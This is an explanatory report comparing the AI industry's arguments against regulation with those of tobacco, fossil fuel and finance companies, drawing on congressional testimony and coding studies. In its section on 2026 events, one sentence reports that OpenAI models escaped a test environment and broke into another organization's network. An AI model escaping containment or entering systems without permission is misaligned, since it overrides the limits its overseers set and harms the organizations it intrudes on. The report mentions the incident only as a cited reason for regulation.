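# How the AI industry argues about regulation, compared with tobacco, fossil fuels and finance

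## What a frame is, and how four industries came to face regulation

Industries that face new regulation usually try to persuade legislators that the rules are unnecessary or would do more harm than good. The AI industry (AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies, their investors and the trade associations that represent them) has often made this case since 2023. It repeats a few arguments: that rules will slow innovation, that China will pull ahead, that costs will ruin companies or drive them abroad, that fifty states will write fifty different laws, and that the evidence of harm is too weak. Cigarette makers, oil and coal companies and banks made similar arguments in earlier decades, and critics of the AI industry often point out the similarity. An argument that resembles one the tobacco industry made can still be correct, and the person making it may well believe it.

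### Frames, and three questions to ask of them

On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chip maker Nvidia, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that "America must win the global AI competition". His first guiding principle was that the United States does best when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology.

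In these lines Huang treats AI as a contest between countries, and a sale abroad as a gain for the home country. He does not mention that Nvidia makes the technology and profits from the sales. Foreign customers accounted for about three-quarters of American semiconductor sales in 2023, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026). Flynn gave this testimony to the same committee in June on behalf of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of 80 companies. Huang also does not mention in this passage that a chip sold abroad could strengthen a rival, although senators had called him to answer questions about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Later in the statement, he did call compliance with export controls essential to national security.

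The senators described the same business differently. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warned against companies that put profit ahead of national security. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of having done that for years. Scott accepted the idea of a race and said that "losing this race is not an option," but he disagreed with Huang about whether Nvidia's conduct was helping to win it.

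A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some of its aspects and so favours one response. In a 1993 article that supplied a widely used definition, the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that people use frames to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Huang defines the problem as the risk that another country will win, and his remedy is to spread American technology.

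Anyone discussing a subject as large as AI has to choose what to include, and supporters of regulation do this too. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked Senate leaders for mandatory safety standards. In their letter, they focus on that summer's AI incidents and on whistleblowers' accounts. They acknowledge that American labs lead the world in innovation, but don't estimate what the standards would cost.

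An industry's action strategy is what it does to gain influence, such as lobbying, donating, suing and funding research, as distinct from what it argues. People who compare AI with tobacco often have the action strategy in mind. Jones and Sunderland (2025), in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*, write mostly about research grants, payments to news outlets and sponsored fellowships in congressional offices. Both work for Issue One, a group that campaigns for technology reform, and many of their examples come from social media. They also quote Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive, who told a House committee in 2020 that the company took a page from tobacco's playbook, though he was talking about making the product addictive rather than about lobbying.

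An argument in a hearing can be true, sincere or effective, and each of these needs its own evidence. To find out whether Huang's principle is true, one would have to know whether foreign buyers of American chips come to depend on American suppliers or use the chips to catch up. The answer would not show whether Huang is sincere, because he could be right while interested only in revenue, or sincerely mistaken.

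Sincerity is the hardest to judge from outside. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, which researchers could compare with the companies' public statements. The AI industry has no comparable archive, so its critics mostly compare what executives say at one time with what they do at another. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, notes that within fifteen months Sam Altman of OpenAI went from calling regulation "essential" before Congress to lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. The institute concludes that the early support was superficial. It may have been, but people can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. Altman's change of position also has no bearing on whether regulation is essential.

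An argument works if legislators act differently because they heard it, but this is hard to show. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a study of six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, Leach (2026) argues that senators took up the industry's ways of talking. In one of her examples, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony, and the metaphor was already familiar.

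### How a hearing works

A legislative hearing is a session, usually public, in which a committee questions invited witnesses. The committee may want to gather information for a bill, check on an agency or a company, or draw attention to an issue. In Congress, the majority party normally chairs the committees, and the chair chooses the subject, the title and most of the witnesses. The minority party can also call witnesses, and commonly gets one on a panel of three or four. A recent record from the U.S. House of Representatives lists the president of the Consumer Technology Association, the chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the clerks marked as "Minority Witness".

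These choices can set much of the frame before anyone speaks. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) was subtitled "How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery". Its witnesses were the mathematician Terence Tao, the head of the organization A11yVets, and founders of two science companies. Testimony about harm would have been nearly off topic. Two days later the Banking Committee gave Huang's hearing a title about oversight of export controls, and he spent it on the defensive.

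Many of the witnesses at hearings are company executives. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2025, all four were, representing OpenAI, the chip designer AMD, the cloud company CoreWeave, and Microsoft. The witnesses at the six hearings Leach studied were more mixed. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but elsewhere in the same paper she counts 21 witnesses, and she labels two professors as both academic and industry. Industry's share could therefore be anywhere from under half to nearly two-thirds.

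Witnesses submit a written statement, read a short version aloud, and then take questions from each member. Members can send further questions afterwards, and groups that aren't testifying can ask the committee to print their views. A statement from the Consumer Technology Association, for example, appears in the record of the U.S. Senate's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025), a hearing with the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. The consumer group Public Citizen opposed a federal bar on state AI laws in the same way in the House, submitting *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*.

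Witnesses choose their words carefully because testimony is public and lying to Congress is a crime. Huang wrote that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China. That statement could be true even if diverted chips did reach China.

Lobbyists work mostly in private. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, they report each quarter who pays them, roughly how much, and which issues and bills they worked on, but they do not have to report what they said or to which legislator. Jones and Sunderland put the large technology companies' spending on lobbying Congress at fifty million dollars for the third quarter of 2025, and the public can read almost none of the arguments this paid for. Testimony is therefore a convenient sample of what an industry argues, but it may not be representative.

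Written comments to agencies are also public, but they usually come after Congress has passed a law. Congress often leaves the details to an agency, which usually has to publish a draft rule and accept comments from anyone. The agency must respond to the significant ones, and a court can throw out the rule if it does not. Comments therefore tend to be long and technical, with cost estimates that the agency's lawyers cannot ignore. Witnesses at a hearing are also speaking to reporters and voters, so they tend to make short arguments about the nation.

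### Preemption and capture

Much of the fight over AI in the United States is about which level of government makes the rules. Preemption means that a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) calls it a well-established tool for securing one predictable standard, and asks for a temporary version while Congress writes a lasting law. ARI and its allies want Congress to set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed. A strict state law would survive under a floor, but full preemption would remove it even if Congress had put little in its place.

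Regulatory capture occurs when regulation consistently serves the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Because capture requires a consistent pattern, an industry does not achieve it just by winning one vote or giving a regulator technical advice. The signs can be ambiguous. In Flynn's testimony, ITI asked Congress for $215 million more for the bureau that licenses chip exports, a 90% increase. The money could improve enforcement of the controls or speed up approval of its members' sales, and ITI gave both reasons.

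### The four industries

The harm from tobacco was disease and early death, first among smokers and later among people who breathed their smoke. Health officials wanted warnings, limits on advertising, smoke-free places and, eventually, power over the product itself. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". Jones and Sunderland recount that the companies used it to accept a responsibility for public health and set up a research committee, which went on to cast doubt on the science. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required a warning on packs in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. The companies settled with most states in 1998, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco.

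The harm from fossil fuels is mainly climate change, which affects people everywhere and for generations. Regulators wanted to cap emissions or put a price on them. The climate scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee in 1988 that warming had begun, and governments agreed a climate convention in 1992. In 1997, before governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the US economy. A bill to cap emissions passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate. Congress turned to subsidies for clean energy in 2022, then cut many of them back in 2025.

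Finance had regulators long before the other industries did, because banks have always been liable to fail and lose their depositors' money. The harms are lost savings, fraud, and crises that put people out of work even if they never dealt with the banks involved. Congress separated commercial from investment banking in 1933 and removed most of the remaining barrier in 1999. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the agency for futures markets, asked whether privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset or rate) needed rules. Congress responded in 2000 by exempting most of them from regulation. The 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, parts of which Congress eased for smaller banks in 2018.

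The harms at issue with AI are more varied, and include discrimination, fraud, danger to children, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over advanced systems. Proposals range from requiring transparency to letting the government stop a release. Altman asked the Senate for regulation in May 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that October. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models. President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. StateScoop reported that the idea soon returned in a White House plan to deny federal funds to states with "burdensome" AI rules. An executive order followed at the end of the year. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*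 (2026) describes it as tying some federal money to state laws and asking White House advisers to draft a national standard that would preempt them.

The pressure grew in 2026. A bipartisan House draft in June would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organization's network. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) cites this episode as a reason for the government to act. The White House already had a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but it was voluntary (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the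 government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On September 29 AI executives met Trump at the White House, and the Speaker of the House promised "steady hands" and no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

### A scale of outcomes

"The industry won" can mean several things, and counting the bills that passed and failed would miss most of them. This report therefore sorts the cases into six outcomes.

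| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated | Legislators reject the proposal or let it lapse, or an executive vetoes it | The veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Delayed | The rule takes effect years after it might have | Congress restricted banks' trading on their own account in 2010; banks had until 2015 to comply |
| Weakened | Legislators pass a milder version | The cigarette warning of 1965, vaguer than the one regulators had drafted |
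| Foreclosed in advance | A law stops regulators or lower governments before they act | The exemption for derivatives in 2000 |
| Adopted | The rule takes effect largely as its supporters proposed | Federal authority over tobacco in 2009 |
| Adopted, later overturned | A court, legislature or new administration removes the rule | Biden's executive order on AI, revoked in 2025 |

One proposal can belong in more than one row. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission wanted cigarette packs and advertisements to warn of death from cancer. In 1965 Congress required only the statement that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and only on packs. The law also barred the commission, for several years, from requiring any warning in advertisements, and barred states from requiring a different warning on packs. Congress had regulated cigarettes, but in a way that gave the industry reason to be content.

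### Where the cases differ

Tobacco is the simplest of the four cases. Smokers enjoy cigarettes, and farmers and shopkeepers earn money from them, but a legislator has almost no wider social benefit to weigh against the deaths. By contrast, people need heat and transport, and most could not buy a house without a loan, so if companies are right that a rule will make fuel more expensive or mortgages harder to get, the loss is serious. The same warning therefore need not carry the same weight from a cigarette company as from a power company.

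Both sides of the AI debate are asking legislators to act on harms and benefits that are mostly still to come. In 1964, by contrast, the Surgeon General could count deaths that smoking had already caused. Altman told senators in 2023 that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that existing systems could not do it. ARI's letter warns of catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks, which are also forecasts, though the incidents of 2026 make some of them easier to believe.

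Senators of both parties now treat AI as a matter of national security, whereas regulating cigarettes in 1964 raised no fear of falling behind the Soviet Union. AI companies are also less united than cigarette makers were for most of their history. Philip Morris broke with other cigarette makers to support federal oversight only in the 2000s, half a century after the Frank Statement. Some leaders of the AI industry have called for rules almost from the start, but as of September 2026, according to the headline of PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), "Trump and Congress are not rushing to act".

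## How researchers identify and count industry arguments

People who compare AI companies to cigarette makers often do so by setting quotations side by side. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) presents this as a game in which readers guess which remarks come from recent commentary on AI and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The game shows that some of the sentences sound alike, but whoever sets it also picks the quotations, and any two industries that have fought regulation for years will have produced a few similar sentences.

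Coding is a more careful method, in which researchers gather texts by a stated rule, cut them into passages and give each passage a label, or code, from a written list. They can then count the labels, and a second person can code the same texts to check whether two readers agree. Tobacco researchers did much of this work early, because lawsuits had opened the companies' files to them.

### The tobacco lists

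Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014), in *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, reviewed 48 articles about the industry's efforts to stop or soften limits on marketing. They counted an argument once for each policy that companies used it against, which came to 86 uses. In 32 of these the companies warned of unintended consequences, such as lost jobs, and in 30 they raised legal objections. In 13 they said that the rule was redundant, and in 11 that the evidence was insufficient. The companies disputed that smoking harms health in only one of those 11, and in the other ten they questioned whether the rule would change anyone's behaviour.

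For *The Policy Dystopia Model*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016) analysed 65 papers, 45 on tobacco taxes and 20 on marketing. Ulucanlar broke the papers down into the smallest units that carried an idea and marked each one as an argument or a technique. The team then looked for a pattern. They concluded that the arguments form a single story, which they call a policy dystopia, in which a proposed rule will fail and will also harm the economy and society.

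Cigarette makers argue against a rule by exaggerating its harms and playing down its benefits. They predict lost jobs, lost tax revenue, more smuggling and expensive lawsuits, and they accuse the government of acting like a nanny. They say the wrong people will gain, such as smugglers from a higher tax, or rich hospitals from a tax set aside for health. They even predict harm to health, arguing that plain packaging leaves companies only price to compete on, so cigarettes get cheaper and people smoke more. They play down the benefits by saying that the science is inconclusive, that the rule will not work, or that voluntary codes are already enough. They say much less about their own profits than about the losses of shopkeepers, farmers and the public treasury.

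Each argument also has a suitable speaker, which Ulucanlar and colleagues call its voice. An economist warns about jobs, a law enforcer about smuggling, a concerned citizen about the nanny state and a scientist about weak evidence. In a 1989 document, Philip Morris planned to speak sometimes under its own name, sometimes as "independent scientists, scientific groups and businessmen", and finally "as the smoker".

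The number of papers that contain an argument depends heavily on the kind of rule they cover. In the 2016 study, 15 papers contain the claim that a policy is regressive, meaning it takes a larger share of a poor person's income, and only six contain the claim that the evidence is weak. Most of the papers were about taxes, and cigarette taxes do fall harder on the poor. Savell and colleagues left taxes out and most often found the argument that a rule infringed the companies' legal rights, such as trademarks and free speech. There is little reason to expect either ranking to hold for AI, where few proposals involve a tax or a ban on advertising.

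Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, widened the list to include alcohol, gambling and highly processed food. They combined 35 earlier studies with interviews, workshops and trial codings. Their taxonomy sorts industry arguments under five headings: companies are good actors; the people who propose strict rules are bad actors; the problem is small and caused by a minority of careless consumers; education and voluntary codes are good solutions; and laws that apply to everyone are bad solutions. The last heading now includes the dystopian predictions, along with a claim familiar from debates about AI, that a policy will reduce "competitiveness, innovation and investment".

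One of the earlier studies had applied the dystopia to the alcohol industry's work on road safety and found it irrelevant, because the companies were not forecasting catastrophe. They presented themselves as in favour of reducing harm, and supported measures such as education campaigns that had little effect on sales. The 2023 taxonomy covers this case because it lists "Corporations support the proposed policy" among the good-actor claims. But this means it has labels both for companies that oppose a bill and for companies that support it. Some AI companies have asked for regulation, and a coder using this taxonomy could classify those requests whether or not they were sincere.

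In *Real-World Application of Unhealthy Commodity Industries’ Corporate Political Activity Research*, Pulido Valente and Cunha Filho (2025) applied the taxonomy to 147 statements from five Portuguese alcohol trade associations. They found examples under every heading, and more than half presented the industry as a good actor. They also had trouble separating the headings. In one statement, an association recommended self-regulation and awareness campaigns as the best way to promote responsible drinking "without hurting businesses". The association was praising the industry and proposing a solution, while also hinting that the alternative would hurt businesses.

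### Lists from outside public health

The economist Albert Hirschman had already made a much shorter list in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a book about arguments against reform since the French Revolution. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) summarizes the list. Opponents say that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve (perversity), make no difference (futility), or endanger something else of value, such as liberty or economic growth (jeopardy). The prediction that plain packs will increase smoking is an example of perversity, and the warning about jobs is an example of jeopardy. Hirschman later defined jeopardy more narrowly in *The American Prospect*, as a threat to older, hard-won reforms.

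Reformers have stock arguments too. Hirschman paired jeopardy with "imminent danger", the claim that only reform can prevent a disaster. ARI's warning to Senate leaders about catastrophic AI risks is an example. A reviewer in the magazine Chronicles pointed out that such warnings are sometimes right, and that conservative objections also have some basis in reality.

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve arguments used by people who accept that climate change is a problem but justify doing little about it. They say that others should act first, that modest measures or new technology will be enough, that action costs too much, or that it is impossible or too late. Lamb and colleagues drew up the list from their own knowledge of the debate, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news from four countries. Several of the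 arguments could easily be adapted for a hearing on AI, including the "free rider" excuse that if one country cuts its emissions, others will take advantage of it.

They acknowledged that people may use these arguments in good faith and that the arguments often contain partial truths. They could not say how often anyone used the arguments. Stern (2020) replied in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that campaigners for climate action can also cause delay, for instance by insisting on transformation and rejecting smaller steps. An argument's meaning also depends on who makes it. A promise of better technology means something different from a government that is opening new oil fields than from one that is closing them, but both promises would get the same label.

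None of these researchers worked from banks' arguments, but Hirschman's terms are general enough to fit finance. A bank that says stricter rules will cut lending is making a jeopardy argument, and one that says risky loans will move to unregulated lenders is arguing perversity or futility. The health taxonomy fits less well, since much of it concerns products that make individual customers ill.

### Two studies of AI

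Of the two studies that look for such arguments in debates about AI, Leach's is closer to what legislators hear. She worked from 15 hours of recorded hearings and coded passages of about three lines each. Her appendix names 21 witnesses, and she labels eight as technology industry, three as partly industry and two as formerly industry.

Leach reports three themes. Witnesses promised vast benefits, treated the spread of AI as inevitable, and presented American companies as defenders of American values, which she calls AI nationalism. She also notices that witnesses described AI as unstoppable and yet easily stunted by rules. Her best evidence concerns the benefits. At the first hearing, Altman mentioned curing cancer, with the caveat that AI could not do this yet. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, named it among AI's "enormously productive uses" without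 that caveat, though he may not have got the idea from Altman.

People outside industry used these themes too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the largest promise, valuing AI with general human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more. He had also signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Leach gives no counts, so her paper cannot show whether industry witnesses used a theme more than other witnesses did. She is the paper's only author and reports no check by a second coder. She also focused from the start on framings that industry dominates, which made her more likely to find them.

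In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, disregard for existing laws and hype, and found 249 instances. They use the word capture loosely, since even a single lobbying campaign counts. They do not claim to measure how much capture occurred or whether any of it changed a law.

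They also recorded the arguments that companies and officials used, and found at least one in 49 of the articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and then to competitiveness, in 12.

The 100 articles combine two samples. The team drew 25 at random from articles that a group of experts had collected from their own reading. For the rest, the team searched Google News for three periods around international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025, kept only Reuters stories, and chose 75 about AI regulation.

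| Argument | Share of the 25 articles from the experts' collection | Share of the 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

As expected, more of the experts' articles contained industry arguments, because the experts had deliberately collected articles about capture. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news, but 13% of 75 articles is ten and 8% is six, and that difference is too small to show that one argument is more popular than the other.

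### Coding one paragraph

An example shows how much judgement coding takes. In April 2024 Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of Deep Media, testified at a hearing about deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) in elections. Leach quotes a short passage in which Gupta warned senators against copying China. A coder who used all the lists might label the passage as follows.

| What Gupta said | Possible code | A second coder's likely objection |
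|---|---|---|
| He wanted to "caution us against" the Chinese model | AI nationalism | He may dislike state control wherever it occurs |
| A law professor describes Chinese, European and American approaches, driven by the state, by rights and by the market | Good actor: industry has expertise | This is a summary of a book and needs no code |
| "So something needs to be done" | Good actor: industry accepts the need for action | He may simply want a law |
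| A state-driven approach does "serious and significant harm to the public" | Dystopia: costs to society; also jeopardy | If he means harm to elections, this is perversity |
| Congress should not adopt China's regulations | AI nationalism | He has said this already, so it should not count twice |

The five labels and the objections to them are all defensible. The labels also leave out Gupta's financial interest. Deep Media sells tools for detecting deepfakes, and a law that required platforms to detect them could bring it customers. A count of industry arguments would still group his warning about China with those of companies that want no law at all. It would not record whether China's rules had harmed the public, which a senator would need to know.

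### Which tobacco arguments have an AI counterpart

The next table compares the tobacco arguments with those reported by Leach and by Birhane and colleagues. "None" means that neither study mentions the argument, though someone may have made it elsewhere.

| Tobacco argument | AI counterpart | How close |
|---|---|---|
| The rule will cost jobs, investment and competitiveness | Regulation stifles innovation; it harms competitiveness | Close |
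| Existing rules or voluntary codes are enough | Red tape; self-regulation | Close |
| Officials are incompetent or misguided | Lawmakers misunderstand the technology | Close |
| The rule violates free speech | Duties to remove illegal online content amount to censorship | Fairly close, though cigarette makers were defending their advertisements |
| Nanny state | Rules keep people from useful or even life-saving products | Partial: the complaint is about access, not about officials who want to run people's lives |
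| There is not enough evidence | Innovation should come first and regulation later | Partial: the plea is to let the technology mature, not to wait for proof of harm |
| The agency has no authority to make the rule | Rules are unclear or fragmented | Partial |
| The rule is unfair to the poor | Altman's request that new laws spare smaller companies | Weak |
| Smuggling will increase | None | |
| Tax revenue will fall | None | |

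The gaps mostly reflect differences between the products. Governments tax cigarettes heavily, and criminals can make money by smuggling them. Chatbot subscriptions generate much less tax revenue and much less profit for smugglers.

Three AI arguments have no close match in the tobacco lists: that a foreign rival will win, that the technology is unstoppable, and that it will bring vast benefits. All three resemble climate arguments that Lamb and colleagues collected: the free-rider excuse, the claim that change is impossible, and optimism about technology. On these points the AI debate is closer to the climate debate than to the tobacco one. The technology arguments match only loosely, because opponents of climate policy cite future inventions as a reason that rules are unnecessary, while AI companies say that rules would delay such inventions.

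### How much weight the counts can bear

Two members of Birhane's team coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. Exact matches are hard to achieve with 27 mechanisms to choose from, and some of the disagreements were simple oversights. Others were about what a mechanism covered. For example, one annotator marked a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, and the other did not. The team decided that only explicit threats should count and dropped the label.

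Birhane and colleagues settled such cases by discussion, which is a normal procedure, but another pair might have decided differently. These agreement figures cover only the mechanisms. For the arguments, annotators wrote notes in their own words and the team then sorted the notes into groups, so the 16% figure for innovation has no published agreement rate. Savell and colleagues had similar trouble in their study of tobacco, and disagreed more often about arguments than about tactics.

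News articles are also a poor substitute for testimony, because reporters decide which remarks to print. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection and 3% of the Reuters articles. The gap probably reflects how they chose the articles more than how much companies lobby.

Companies also adjust their arguments to their audience. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of public comments on federal rules in general, found that 63% of industry's claims concerned economic costs and benefits, which agencies have to weigh, while law firms put 67% of their claims in legal or constitutional terms. A company may talk to senators about China and to an agency about compliance costs, so a count of the arguments it makes to one will not show what it argues to the other.

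Industry-wide totals can also mislead. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence cited in comments on AI rules and reports that businesses most often cited their own research. On one reading of its results, the risk comes from a small set of organizations that do this repeatedly, not from the industry as a whole.

A more serious limitation of the tobacco lists is how researchers chose their texts. Savell and colleagues included an article only if it described the industry's attempts to influence regulation. Ulucanlar and colleagues began by rejecting the assumption that companies deal openly and honestly with governments. This was reasonable for tobacco, given what the companies' files contained. But a list made this way records what companies said against rules that the researchers considered justified. It cannot show how often people say the same things when they oppose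 a bad rule, or when they are sincere. An honest economist who expects a rule to reduce employment gets the same code as a lobbyist who made up the job losses. Pulido Valente and Cunha Filho point out that even a minister who repeats an industry's arguments may do so out of shared ideology, without any coordination.

Researchers would need a comparison group to separate these cases. They could code objections from independent economists, civil liberties groups and companies with nothing at stake, across many proposed rules, including some that legislators later regretted. They could then check how often each argument proved correct. If cigarette makers warned about costs in nine fights out of ten, and honest opponents of bad rules did so equally often, the warning would not help a legislator tell the two kinds of opponent apart.

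## The argument that regulation stifles innovation

In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues coded, this was the most common argument against AI rules. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will bring large benefits.
2. The proposed rule would slow its development or its spread.
3. The benefits lost to the delay are worth more than the harm the rule would prevent.
4. Legislators should therefore wait, or keep the rule narrow.

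The third premise compares the cost of delay with the harm a rule prevents. If a technology is worth B dollars a year and a rule delays it by d years, the delay costs B × d. If the rule also reduces the chance of a disaster costing H dollars by p, that reduction is worth p × H on average. The rule does more harm than good if B × d is larger than p × H. For example, using invented numbers, a three-month delay to a technology worth $400 billion a year costs $100 billion. Legislators should pass the rule if it makes a $20 trillion disaster one percentage point less likely, which is worth $200 billion, but the industry is right to oppose it if it reduces the chance by only a tenth of a point, which is worth $20 billion.

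Real cases are more complicated, because a rule can also prevent small, frequent harms or keep a product off the market for good. But anyone who makes the argument needs some idea of all four quantities. Witnesses usually say a lot about B, much less about d, and very little about p or H.

### What witnesses offer as evidence

In his written statement to the Senate in May 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Sam Altman predicted that the good from advanced AI "will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude" and forecast AI agents, scientific breakthroughs and useful robots within three years (Altman, 2025). He did not discuss regulation in the statement.

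Two weeks later Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that European and state rules were squeezing American developers. He said costly, contradictory regulation was "a sure-fire recipe for destroying a technological revolution" (Thierer, 2025, *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*). He asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI rules and said existing law on civil rights, defective products and deceptive business practices already covered harms from AI.

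Thierer supported the first premise with government figures showing that the digital economy produced over $4 trillion of output in 2022. For the claim that AI rules would reduce growth, he cited two papers on whether advanced AI could make the economy grow explosively, but neither measures how much a state law would reduce that growth. He also cited an estimate of compliance costs, which is more relevant, but a company can pay those costs without slowing down.

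His precedents for a moratorium are narrower than they sound. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access or singling out online sales for tax, but left their consumer protection laws in place. A 2004 law restricted federal safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft. Congress first set this "learning period" to end in 2012 and has since extended it to 2028.

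Supporters of the argument mostly cite Europe as evidence that rules slow innovation. In September 2025 Thierer, in *Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), told another subcommittee that evidence showed regulation had "devastated the European digital economy", and cited two newspaper articles. Senator Ted Cruz had made a similar case in May, opening the hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, that the American one was now more than 50% larger, and that nearly all of the difference came from technology and shale. Shale has nothing to do with internet rules, and Europe also has many languages, less venture capital and a slower-growing population. Regulation may well explain part of the gap, but this comparison cannot show how much.

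According to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, Republican House staff asked in their memo for Thierer's May hearing how the EU's AI Act served as "a cautionary tale for overregulation". Most of the Act's duties did not yet apply at the time.

Executives tend to object most forcefully to prior approval, which would require a company to get the government's permission before releasing a model. At the May Senate hearing, Cruz asked how harmful such a system would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He said that developers need computing power, algorithms and data, and that a rule restricting any of these makes their models worse. Brad Smith of Microsoft said that preapproval would "really slow innovation". Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, then said he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing preapproval.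 When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but that he was increasingly afraid of policy going too far.

In June 2026, a year later, the proposal was no longer hypothetical, and Altman visited Washington to ask legislators to pay for more government testing of models but not to require approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. This position is more precise than opposing regulation, and in it he identifies the requirement he thinks would cause the delay.

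The Information Technology Industry Council made a vaguer argument that month. Flynn told senators that AI depends on a "stack" of connected layers, from chips to applications, and that regulation in one area "will have ripple effects across other layers". A rule on models, for example, would affect how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centres, which would in turn affect the market for chips. This is plausible, but he didn't estimate how large these effects would be or say whether they would be positive or negative. A rule requiring more safety testing could increase demand for chips. He also asked Congress for more money for the federal centre that tests frontier models, so his association evidently doesn't think all government scrutiny is harmful.

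Supporters of regulation often reverse the second premise. Turner Lee (2025), in *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that they will not trust it without consumer protection. She noted that even the Trump administration's AI plan lists distrust as an obstacle. Revell (2026), in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*, reported that Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, told the panel in September 2026 that effective governance does not slow innovation. Vogel's claim covers only "effective" governance, so it leaves open whether other regulation slows innovation. Turner Lee did not measure the effect of consumer protection on adoption, so her version of the premise is about as well supported as Thierer's.

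Some evidence that rules can help comes from the industry. Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave told senators in 2025 that agreed standards would speed things up by giving everyone a common vocabulary. In June 2026, after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model, AI executives began asking for a formal framework. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that they found the improvised controls worse than anything Biden had proposed. Without a statute, they were less sure what the government would allow.

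### Regulating uses and not the technology

Some opponents of broad AI laws propose that governments punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. Perault (2025) made this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He wrote that no single law regulates how companies build computers, but a person who uses one to commit a crime is liable. In its podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm also argues that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. It wants legislators to wait until they better understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing technology.

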